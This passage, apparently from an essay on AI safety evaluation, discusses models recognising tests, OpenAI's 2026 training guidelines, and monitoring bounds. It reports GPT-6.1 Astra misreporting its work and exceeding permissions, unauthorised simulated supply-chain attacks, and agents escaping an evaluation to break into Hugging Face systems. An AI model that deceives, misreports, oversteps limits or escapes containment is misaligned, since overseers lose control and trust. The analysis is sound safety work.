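Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice. Some evidence suggests that models do notice tests unprompted. Li and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's own tests, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator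 that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. A developer who knows that a model recognises tests therefore can't assume that the test results always err in the same direction.

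### Developers' decisions in 2026

OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published in September 2026, call for tracking whether a model recognises tests during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend thresholds that block further progress if a model recognises tests too often. They also recommend that automatic graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, so they don't supply the argument for premise 7.

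The same month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company still finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying within permission. A combined loss has to settle this conflict between task and safety, which in this case appeared in a model close to release.

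The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and said that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often the public version would attack anything. The runs do show that the model could disregard explicit limits, which refutes any claim that it always respects them. If it had respected the limits in every run, that would have been weaker evidence that it always does, because it may have recognised the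 test.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, OpenAI said the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It also monitors frontier models in most deployments, including all internal deployments that involve tools.

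Monitoring measures behaviour in deployment directly, so the shift bound is unnecessary for monitored traffic. If a perfect monitor checks 10,000 randomly chosen, independent answers from real use and finds none harmful, the 3/n bound limits the harm rate in that traffic to 0.03%. If the monitor catches only 90% of harmful answers, the limit rises to about 0.033%. But developers usually estimate a monitor's catch rate from known examples, and that rate may be much lower for new kinds of harm.
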